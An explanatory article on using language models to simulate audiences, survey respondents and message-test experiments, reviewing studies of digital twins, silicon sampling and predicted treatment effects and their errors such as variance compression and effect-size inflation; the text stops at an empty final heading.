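# Language models as simulators of human responses for testing and optimizing messages

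## What does it mean to simulate an audience with a language model?

Simulating an audience with a language model means using the model to predict how a group of people would answer a question or respond to a message, without asking them. A health department might want to know which of two vaccine reminders brings in more patients, or a campaign which of two adverts moves more voters. The usual way to find out is to show the messages to people and compare their responses. A simulator (any language-model method that takes a message and an audience and returns a predicted response) is far cheaper. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports that 60,360 simulated interviews of 27 questions each cost roughly $300 or $600, depending on whether the model answered all the questions at once. How far to trust the predictions depends heavily on which quantity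 is being predicted.

### Why a text predictor might carry information about people

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, given all the text before it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. Formally, the model is a conditional distribution $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$ over tokens. To write a passage, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. To simulate a person's answer to a survey question, a researcher puts a description of the person and the question into the text, and the model's continuation is a guess at the answer.

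Why would the guess be any good? Training rewards the model for giving high probability to what people in fact wrote. A post complaining about rent control goes on differently when a landlord wrote it than when a tenant did, so a model that predicts both posts well has picked up something about how landlords and tenants differ. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, distinguish two routes by which this happens. An implicit route runs through ordinary text, where people haggle, complain, review products and explain their choices. An explicit route runs through published social science, which states the regularities outright. (The preference for low prices turns up as a formula in economics textbooks and as a complaint about crooked grain traders in the Book of Amos.)

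Both routes have problems. A model that has read about a famous experiment may repeat the published result, which can be mistaken for a prediction. Text is also a selective record of people, because writers choose what to post, editors what to print, and developers what to train on.

### What a randomized message test measures

A message simulator is meant to replace a randomized experiment. In such an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show one group the message and a control group nothing (or something irrelevant), then ask everyone the same question. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the difference between their average answers estimates the treatment effect. Researchers report this effect in percentage points, points on a rating scale, or standard deviations, which allow comparison across different scales.

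The estimate is noisy. If 50% of 1,000 people in the control group support a policy and 53% of 1,000 people who saw the message do, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 2.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −1 to +7 points. Comparing two messages is harder. A 1-point gap between them reaches twice its standard error only with about 20,000 people per message. Recruiting that many people is expensive, which makes simulators attractive. The noise also makes simulators hard to check, because the estimates they are checked against are imprecise.

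### Three ways to get a prediction

The most direct method is to describe the study and ask the model for the result, without having it play a respondent. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for an average effect and a range. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the median error was 0.053 standard deviations on results that came out after its training data ended.

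In silicon sampling, the researcher writes many personas (short descriptions of people), has the model answer as each one, and averages the answers. Each persona serves as a simulated respondent. If the description comes from one real person's earlier answers or interview, the simulated respondent is a digital twin of that person. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, built a digital twin for each of several thousand members of its survey panel. According to its *Methodology* (2026), each prompt contained the panelist's demographics, past votes and 71 earlier survey answers. The model then answered the questionnaire one question at a time, with its previous answers added to the prompt.

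Both of these methods normally use a prompted simulator, which is a general model given instructions but no special training. The remaining option is to train a predictor on records of what people did. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) made fine-tuned simulators by further training existing models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 past experiments.

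For survey answers, evidence suggests that silicon sampling is less accurate than asking the model once for the whole distribution of responses, even though it takes much more work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 opinion questions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It measured total variation distance, which is the share of answers one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaging personas gave a distance of 0.46 from the human results, while asking for the whole distribution gave 0.22. Silicon sampling did worse because each persona's answers hardly varied. In 57% of the persona-question pairs they repeated, the model returned the same answer all 50 times, where a group of real people fitting that description would have split. Jang and colleagues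 attribute much of this to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

Pew Research Center also notes that asking a model for aggregates is generally more accurate than using twins, but Pew used twins because they allow breakdowns by subgroup and show where a model goes wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a city will vote on a new bus line, and its transport office has two leaflets. Leaflet A is about shorter journeys and leaflet B is about cleaner air. The office writes four personas and looks up what share of voters each one stands for. It opens a fresh conversation with the model, describes the person, and asks how strongly that person supports the bus line from 0 to 100. That is the control. It does the same with leaflet A in the prompt, and again with leaflet B, then repeats everything 20 times and averages. The numbers are invented:

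| Persona | Share of voters | No leaflet | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired homeowner who drives | 30% | 30 | 34 | 28 |
| Parent who commutes by car | 40% | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| Nurse without a car | 20% | 70 | 72 | 76 |
| Student | 10% | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Weighted average | | 51.0 | 55.8 | 53.2 |

The predicted treatment effect of leaflet A is 55.8 − 51.0 = 4.8 points, and that of leaflet B is 2.2 points, so the office prints A. This result depends on the weights, because if the four personas counted equally, both leaflets would have a predicted effect of exactly 3.5 points. The office needed no random assignment, because the same persona can be shown every version in separate conversations with no memory of the others, which is impossible with a human participant.

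Suppose the office also runs a real test, large enough to make noise negligible, and finds average support of 44 with no leaflet, 46 with A and 45 with B. The simulator was 7 points off on support for the bus line, but it correctly ranked A above B. Its estimates of both leaflets' effects were more than twice the real ones, a common fault in simulated treatment effects called effect-size inflation.

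### Four targets, roughly in order of difficulty

The level of opinion is the simplest target to simulate, meaning the share of people who approve or the average strength of support. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 46% of the digital twins. This 12-point overestimate equaled the average size of the error across nearly 300 questions.

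Some of that error cancels when estimating the effect of a message against a control. If the model overstates support by the same amount with and without the leaflet, the estimated effect is correct. But the effect is also much smaller than the level of support, so the remaining error can still be large by comparison. In the bus example, the simulator was 7 points too high without a leaflet and 9.8 points too high with leaflet A. Most of the error cancels, but the remaining 2.8 points are more than the true effect of 2 points.

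Message ranking depends on the difference between two effects, which is smaller still (1 point in the example). Inflating every effect by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but an error specific to one message can, as when a model overestimates the effect of statistics relative to personal stories. When two competent writers have produced messages with the same aim, even a small error of this kind may reverse the order.

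One particular person's reaction is even harder to predict, because errors about individuals are not averaged out. Researchers also cannot directly observe a message's effect on one person, because the same person cannot answer both after seeing it and without having seen it. They therefore compare the answers of a person's digital twin with that person's own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) did this for 164 outcomes in 19 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2.

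Other results on twins sound far better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites two projects in which twins reached 85% and 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. These figures conflict less with the correlations than they seem to. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes is right 80% of the time, but its answers contain no information about who says no and so do not raise the correlation. Hullman and colleagues also argue that a good match in one setting does not statistically guarantee a good match in the next.

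### How to read the scores

The simplest score is average error, the average absolute difference between predicted and real figures, in percentage points. Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the real values. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and does not depend on scale. Predicted effects of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points against real ones of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a perfect correlation of 1 but an average error of 2.5 points. These predictions would be good enough for choosing between messages, but not for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, because they double the size of every effect.

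A correlation pooled across many topics can also make a simulator look better than it is. The simulator may have learned only that messages on obscure issues move people more than messages on abortion. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two leaflets about buses.

Then there is noise in the human results. Even a perfect simulator would not correlate perfectly with measured effects, because each measured effect is the true one plus sampling error. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured effects that is real:

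$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the reliability is 4/(4+4) = 0.5. A perfect simulator's predictions would then correlate at about 0.71 with the measured effects, and an observed correlation of 0.50 would be corrected to 0.71. The correction is fair in principle, but it is unreliable when rival messages work about equally well. Almost none of the measured variation is real in that case, so the correction divides by a number near zero and can give almost any result.

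Vivalt makes the equivalent correction to squared errors by subtracting each result's squared standard error from the prediction's squared error. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0213 on all the questions it was eligible for. On those with a usable standard error, it was 0.0145 after correction.

### Where the idea came from

The term silicon sampling comes from Argyle and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies and turned each one's race, gender, age, ideology, party and so on into a first-person backstory. They then read off the probability that the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" would continue with the Republican's name or the Democrat's. The backstories address an obvious objection, that people who write on the internet are not the electorate. In the formula

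$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

the model only has to supply the chance of a vote $V$ given a background $B$, while the survey supplies how common each background is.

Whether the model gets that conditional part right depends on what they named algorithmic fidelity, which is how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those within human subgroups. They proposed four tests of it. The model's answers should pass for human, let a reader infer the background behind them, follow naturally from the prompt, and reproduce the correlations found in human data.

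The simulated Republican vote share was 39.1% for 2012 (40.4% among the real participants), 43.2% for 2016 (47.7%), and 47.2% for 2020 (41.2%). The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training data ended. In 2020, simulated and real individual votes agreed 97% of the time among strong partisans and 53% among pure independents, which is close to chance. Since the backstory stated the person's party, a fair amount of the success probably came from the prompt. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate specific individuals, and they warned that the same fidelity could help people target groups for manipulation.

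Their study concerned opinions and votes. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated classic experiments instead, and suggested that these may be harder to simulate because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock the experimenter ordered, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 real participants. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new obedience scenario. When they asked general-knowledge questions, most participants simulated by some of the newer models gave the melting point of aluminum exactly right, a fault they called hyper-accuracy distortion.

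In 2023, Horton introduced the economists' version, *Homo silicus*, a simulated counterpart to the rational *Homo economicus* of theory. Researchers can give it a budget and preferences and observe how it behaves. In one example, a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. In the current version of the paper, which uses GPT-4 for this example, socialist personas call the increase unfair, libertarian personas mostly accept it, and larger increases generally draw more disapproval. Horton and colleagues now describe the GPT-3 models used in their first draft as "woefully out-of-date", which is also true of the other early numbers.

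Those early models varied their answers too little, though, and this weakness persists in newer ones. In about half of the shovel scenarios, all 100 answers from a given persona were identical. Lam and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with 2,012 real survey respondents in Singapore and found that it estimated average opinions moderately well but still made people too much alike, a tendency known as variance compression.

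## How closely do simulated respondents match real opinion surveys?

Simulated respondents are easiest to check against surveys, because polling organizations have thousands of real answers for comparison. So far, simulated samples often match the majority opinion on a question, but in most tests their percentages are off by more than a real poll's would be.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center gave its digital twins, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, three questionnaires that panel members had answered in January, March and April 2026. The first wave had 6,700 twins, the second 3,398 and the third 4,981. Each twin got the questions in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if that person had taken the survey in Spanish. Pew also had GPT-5.1 write notes on every panelist from the viewpoint of a social scientist, to bring out what the raw answers only imply.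 Given this preparation, careless prompting is unlikely to explain the results.

The average error was 11.3 percentage points in January, 14.7 in March and 11.2 in April. A good random sample of several thousand people is usually within a point or two of the truth, so noise in the human results explains little of this error. The error was above 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The average error was larger within most subgroups. Pew Research Center reports 16.1 points for Republicans (including people who lean Republican), 15.1 for Black adults, 13.6 for Democrats and 11.9 for college graduates.

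Many of the worst misses were cases of false unanimity, where a common view became a nearly universal one:

| Answer | Real respondents | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| China gains more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| Likely to follow the World Cup (Hispanic adults) | 42% | 97% |
| Billionaires are bad for the country (Democrats) | 45% | 86% |
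| Favorable view of Israel (Republicans) | 58% | 95% |
| Correctly identifies a First Amendment right | 52% | 98% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% |

The twins had a similar problem on the abortion question in the last row, even though their total was close to the real one. Among real adults, 23% wanted abortion to be legal in all cases and 11% wanted it illegal in all cases, compared with 13% and 0% of the twins. Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human panel. People were also about four times as likely as the twins to choose "not sure".

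The twins' answers were also out of date. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's approval fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while his approval among the twins was 46% both times. Pew had last measured approval that high in early 2025. Nearly all of the error was among Republicans, whose approval had dropped without a matching drop among their twins. The average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, so sticking to questions with a long polling history would not have avoided the problem.

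Accuracy also depends on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares the January results with a second run on GPT-5.1, whose average error was about 2 points higher. More seriously, the two models were wrong on different questions. In the human survey, 69% of adults were dissatisfied with the country's direction, compared with 70% in the Opus 4.6 results and 100% in the GPT-5.1 results. But when adults were asked whether most big problems have clear solutions, 56% said yes, and GPT-5.1 was 1 point off while Opus 4.6 was 31 points off. GPT-5.1 tended toward the ends of a scale and Opus 4.6 toward the middle, so a pollster who ran only one model could not have known which way to correct the results.

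### Twins built from interviews

The best-known favorable result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story and views on society. The prompt for each person's simulated twin contained the whole interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, twice, two weeks apart.

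The second round is there because people are not consistent. On average, participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The twins matched 68.85% of the original answers, and dividing one by the other gives what Park and colleagues call normalized accuracy:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

A score of 1 would mean that the twin predicts a person's answers as accurately as that person repeats them when asked again. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, for a score of 0.33, and twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interview raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85, a smaller gain than the 0.85 alone might suggest.

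In November 2026 Park and colleagues rewrote the paper with new results from Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched 72.8% of answers, compared with 79.5% for the participants themselves, a normalized accuracy of about 0.92. Twins given only demographics matched 60.4%. Shorter interviews would probably be enough, since deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered the accuracy of interview-only twins by only 2.3 points, from 69.4% to 67.1%.

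Does this show that the model understands the person, or that it looks up the answer? A bit of both. The transcripts state the answer outright for about one in ten of the scored questions, and give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. (Someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.)

### Why another team found so little

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, since published in *Science Advances*), Peng, Gui and colleagues also gave their twins plenty of information, using each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared each person's responses with their twin's. The average correlation was about 0.2.

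Peng and colleagues scored the accuracy of each answer as one minus the error divided by the length of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The full twins averaged 0.748, personas with only 14 demographic facts 0.746, the model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. By this measure, adding hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, abilities and tastes improved on demographics alone by almost nothing. The added answers did help somewhat with telling people apart, since the correlation was 0.197 for full twins, 0.145 for demographic personas and 0.080 for the model with no information.

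Peng's results conflict with those of Park and colleagues partly because the two teams computed correlations differently. Park's team computed them across questions for each participant, while Peng's computed them across participants for each question. Suppose nearly everyone rates honesty as very important and stamp collecting as unimportant. A twin based only on this pattern will correlate well with any given person across the two questions, but it can't predict which of two people cares more about honesty. Most research needs to predict such differences between people.

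The questions differed as well. A life-story interview and a set of attitude questions are fairly closely related to the General Social Survey, which is largely about attitudes and circumstances. But the extra information did not improve predictions when Park and colleagues tested five economic games, in which people decide how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. The twins' average error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a 0-to-1 scale, whatever the prompt contained, and predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. The two projects suggest that personal data help much more when the questions are close to what the data cover.

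The newer model probably matters too. In a check that copies one of Peng's, the demographic twins of Park and colleagues agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person they simulated 61% of the time. The twins with interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person they simulated 73%.

Both teams also report the gap between the twins' average answer and the human average, in standard deviations. Peng and colleagues found a gap of 0.35, which they compare to the error from asking about ten people. Park and colleagues found a gap of 0.31 with demographics and 0.16 with the full information. Even the smallest of these gaps equals 8 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question, which would be a large error for a poll.

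Accuracy varies across demographic groups. The twins in Peng's project tended to be more accurate for participants with high education and income, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*. Pew likewise found that, among education groups, the error was smallest for college graduates.

*SimBench*, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to put such results on one scale. It combines 20 datasets on matters from moral decisions to economic choices. The best model scored 40.80 out of 100. Scores rose steadily with each multiplication of model size, but giving a model more time to reason did not help. The models had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups. Training them to follow instructions made them better on questions where people mostly agree and worse on those where people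 are divided.

### Elections

All of these tests are weakened by the possibility that the results, or results much like them, were in the model's training data. Forecasting elections that have not happened yet avoids this problem. The polling company Verasight froze its simulated forecasts for 14 US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 vote. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a population model it had fitted to the 2024 election, and had an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, estimate how each would vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports an error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10.

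Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this is the result it would have wanted. It is also not a rout. The error here is a root-mean-square error, which can be split into a lean that all the races share and a part that differs from race to race:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

The simulation leaned 5.7 points too Republican on average, and the polls 3.8 points. Removing these average leans leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, this small gap could easily be due to chance. But the simulation started from personas that already reproduced the 2024 result, a large advantage that few survey questions offer.

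In an earlier Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built the strongest simulated poll they could, using census records and about 15,000 real interviews to describe the personas. Its average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. It was off by 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, about what one would expect from repeating a real poll of 1,000 people. Party loyalty predicts both answers almost perfectly. The errors were larger on two questions that party loyalty predicts poorly: 12.8 points on how many people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, and 11 points on a question about the federal budget. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a bigger sample reduces random noise and the model's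 mistakes are not random.

Some of the best survey figures come from methods that give the language model a smaller role. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system in which a language model adjusts a conventional statistical estimate. On questions held out from training, the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.045, meaning that about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. The statistical model alone was already close, at 0.051, and using the national figure gave 0.056.

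### Variance compression, stereotypes and wording

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about simulated respondents in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They had ChatGPT answer survey questions as different personas and compared the results with the American National Election Studies. The averages were about right, but the answers varied far less than people's answers do. The links between people's characteristics and their opinions were also unreliable, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, note that later researchers have generally cited the 2024 paper as an example of success because of the averages.

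A model that always gives the most likely answer for a persona can produce both variance compression, which makes people too similar, and stereotyping, which makes groups too different. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would answer yes to a yes/no question, in a population with equal numbers of each. Every simulated Democrat then says yes and every simulated Republican says no. The total is still 50%, which is correct, but the disagreement within each party has vanished and the gap between the parties has grown from 40 points to 100. On a rating scale, the most likely answer is often a moderate one, so the overall spread shrinks as well.

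Park and colleagues measured both effects. The standard deviation of answers from demographic twins was 0.70 times that of the real participants, and 0.87 times when the prompt included interviews and surveys. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among twins prompted with interviews and surveys. Real people gave many answers that did not fit their politics, more than the twins did.

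In Pew's test, where each twin had to give a single answer, simulated partisans were often too uniform. An obvious fix is to ask the model for the probability of each answer instead. When Morris and colleagues did this, they found the opposite problem. Their simulated partisans were not partisan enough, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. These errors partly canceled out in the national totals, which is why the totals looked much better. The way of asking may explain some of the difference between the two projects, but they also used different models and personas.

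Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that the models relied heavily on a persona's party and much less on anything else. The models were therefore much less accurate for people whose party is a poor guide to their opinions, such as Black Republicans. This undercuts the common sales argument that simulation is most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach.

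Reordering the facts the models were given about each person, without changing their wording, could move the estimated level of public support by 10 points or more. Question wording and order affect human surveys too, but the order in which a file lists a person's age and party doesn't affect that person's answers. Because it is so easy to try another prompt, someone with a preferred conclusion could keep rearranging the facts until the models produce it.

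### Why a poor pollster might still compare messages well

As in the bus example, an error that is the same with and without a message cancels out of the treatment effect. Tests like Pew's measure only the error without a message, so they cannot show how much of it would cancel. A simulator that is exactly right without the message but 3 points too high with it would do well on such a test and still overstate the message's effect by 3 points.

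The twins' outdated view of Trump is a less serious problem for message testing than it seems, because they had not been given the news, and a message test puts the new information in the prompt. False unanimity is more worrying. If 100% of simulated adults are already dissatisfied with the country, no message can raise that figure, so the simulation will show zero effect for both good and bad messages.

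There is some direct evidence that simulated differences between conditions can track real ones even when the simulated levels are wrong. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the participants and their twins. The best-informed twins overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. This is effect-size inflation again, and it comes partly from compressed variance, since the effects are measured in standard deviations. Even so, simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92. But five experiments are very few, and their real effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 standard deviations, which makes them much easier to rank than the effects of two competent leaflets about the same bus line.

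## Can language models predict the results of experiments on people?

Park and colleagues compared simulated effects with real ones in only five experiments. In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published a larger comparison in *Nature*, covering 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. But the predicted effects were roughly twice as large as the real ones, and the predictions were less accurate when many treatments had the same aim, as they usually do when someone is choosing between messages.

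### How the largest test worked

All 70 experiments used nationally representative US samples, and the original researchers registered their plans before collecting data. Registration makes it harder to leave out failed comparisons, so the collection should contain a fair share of small effects and null results.

Ashokkumar and colleagues used silicon sampling, following the same basic steps as in the bus example, with the messages, questions and answer scales from the original studies. Each fictional participant had a profile listing age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview, according to the German newspaper article *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* (taz, 2026). The main addition was to repeat the simulation with differently worded prompts and average the results, a technique called an ensemble.

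If $\bar y_{p,k}$ is the average simulated answer under prompt wording $p$ in condition $k$, and condition 0 is the control, the predicted treatment effect over $P$ wordings is

$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(\bar y_{p,k} - \bar y_{p,0}\right)$$

The ensemble is used because the wording of a prompt strongly affects the model's predictions, as Shor and colleagues showed by reordering the facts about a persona. If a single wording is typically off by 4 points and the errors of different wordings are unrelated, the average of 16 wordings is typically off by 1 point. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the wordings share.

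*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the August 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gave more detailed figures for a slightly different set of 476 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, compared with 0.79 for forecasts by lay people. The working paper described GPT-4 as equaling or surpassing human forecasters, but the *Nature* version only describes the accuracy as similar, which seems the safer reading of such a small gap.

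People and the model also seem to make somewhat different mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the *Nature* study, notes that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. One would expect this if their errors only partly overlap. For example, if both forecasts are typically 4 points off and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average is typically about 3.5 points off.

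A model can also predict results well without simulating respondents. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the previous model. This is only one experiment, but the gap between the two models is a reason not to judge the method by weak models.

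### Replications in psychology and marketing

Other researchers have tested simulators on journal articles, with less impressive results. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to simulate the 156 experiments in 50 articles from five psychology and management journals, with as many simulated participants as there had been real ones. In all the experiments, participants responded to a written scenario, which suits a language model. Even so, Cui and colleagues had to adapt the prompts for about a third of the studies, for instance where the model had ignored a critical part of the scenario.

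An effect counted as replicated if it had the same direction as in the original experiment and was statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would be unlikely if there were no true effect. The models replicated 73% to 81% of main effects, which are the simple differences between conditions.

However, when experiments found no significant effect in people, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. The totals that Cui and colleagues report imply that GPT-4's result was significant for about 85% of the effects that were significant in people and 68% of those that were not, so a significant result from GPT-4 does little to distinguish between the two. Some of the human null results may be true effects that the original studies were too small to detect, so the models' record is probably a bit better than this. The more serious problem is that significance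 depends on the amount of noise and the number of participants. In a simulation, noise is artificially low and the researcher can have as many participants as the budget allows.

The correlation across effects avoids this problem. Cui and colleagues compared the ranking of simulated effects with the ranking of real ones and found overall correlations of 0.48 to 0.51, with about 0.6 in psychology and 0.35 in management. Journal articles are a noisier benchmark than registered experiments on national samples, so model error may not explain all of the gap from 0.85.

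GPT-4 also did worse on studies involving race. It replicated 42% of the main effects in studies with race variables and 77% of those in other studies. Claude replicated 78% and 81%, so this weakness isn't inherent to language models. Cui and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid controversial answers may cause it.

Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, ran a similar test on marketing research, which is closer to message testing. (Yeykelis works at the company Viewpoints AI.) They took 133 findings from the *Journal of Marketing*, created 19,447 personas with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and showed them the original adverts and packaging, including the pictures. The personas reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%).

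Here a null finding counted as reproduced if the simulation also found nothing. The breakdown by strength of evidence shows the same weakness as in psychology:

| Result in the original human study | Reproduced by personas |
|---|---|
| Very strong evidence of an effect (p below 0.001) | 54 of 65 (83%) |
| Weaker but significant evidence (p from 0.001 to 0.05) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| No significant effect | 15 of 31 (48%) |

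A weakly supported finding is more likely to have been a fluke, so the simulator may have been right not to reproduce some of the findings in the middle row. That doesn't explain the failures in the bottom row, where the real messages had no effect but the simulation still showed one in about half of cases.

### Why the predicted effects are too large

In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues found that multiplying the predictions by 0.56 brought them in line with the measured effects, so a predicted 10 points should be read as 5.6. It is tempting to conclude that the model simply believes people are nearly twice as persuadable as they are. That is only part of it. If 0.56 is the slope of the best-fitting line, then

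$$0.56 = r \times \frac{\text{spread of real effects}}{\text{spread of predicted effects}}$$

With $r = 0.85$, the predicted effects were about 1.5 times as spread out as the real ones. The rest of the shrinkage is needed because the predictions were imperfect, and any imperfect forecast with the same spread as the real results would need some shrinkage. Human forecasters also overestimated effects, according to taz.

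Variance compression adds to the inflation when researchers measure effects in standard deviations, as in Park's five experiments. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4's standard deviations were 45% smaller than in the human studies, while its differences between conditions were 147% larger. For Claude, the figures were 52% and 271%. Researchers can easily correct for the compressed variance by reporting effects in points or dividing by a human standard deviation. The exaggerated differences between conditions would remain, and they accounted for more of the inflation.

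Simulated respondents may overreact because, as Cui and colleagues point out, models don't get tired or distracted. I expect this to matter a great deal for messages, since people skim leaflets while a model processes every word of its prompt.

 Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though, because the amount of inflation varies so much between models.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. In the simulated ratings, it explained 0.2% with GPT-5.2, 0.1% with Gemma (a mid-sized Google model) and 16.8% with a very small Llama model from Meta. The label's effect was roughly 0.1 standard deviations for people and 0.9 for Llama.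 The GPT-5.2 result shows that a model can avoid inflating the size of an effect, at least in one experiment.

A factor like 0.56 therefore can't be carried over to another model or another kind of experiment. Anyone who needs the size of an effect has to estimate the correction from human results on similar messages, using the same model and prompts.

### Did the models remember the results?

GPT-4's training data included a great deal of published social science, so a correct prediction might just be a recollection. The best test uses experiments whose results were not available when training ended. In the working paper, the correlation for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data was 0.90, higher than the overall figure. The two sets contained different experiments, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 did better on unfamiliar studies. The *Nature* version also reports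 high correlations for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the cutoff. Vivalt's forecasts of later economics results also suggest that correct predictions are not just recollection.

The other checks are weaker. Cui and colleagues reasoned that memorization should help most with older, freely available and highly cited articles. GPT-4 replicated 75% of main effects from before 2022 and 68% of later ones. It replicated 74% of those from open-access articles and 65% of those from paywalled ones, and about the same share from more and less cited articles. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the first two are in the direction expected from memorization, and a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

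Yeykelis and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice test in which it had to choose between a verbatim passage from an article and three paraphrases of it. On four of the five articles, it always chose the same wrong passage, and on the fifth it was right 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a model that doesn't recognize an article's wording could still have learned its main finding from an abstract or a news story.

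This evidence makes it unlikely that recall of specific results explains the high correlations. The models may still have learned from thousands of earlier studies what such experiments usually find, which would help them predict the results of new studies that resemble old ones. Relying on this knowledge is fine for testing a fairly ordinary message, but it would help less with a message unlike anything researchers have tried.

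### Predicting who responds differently

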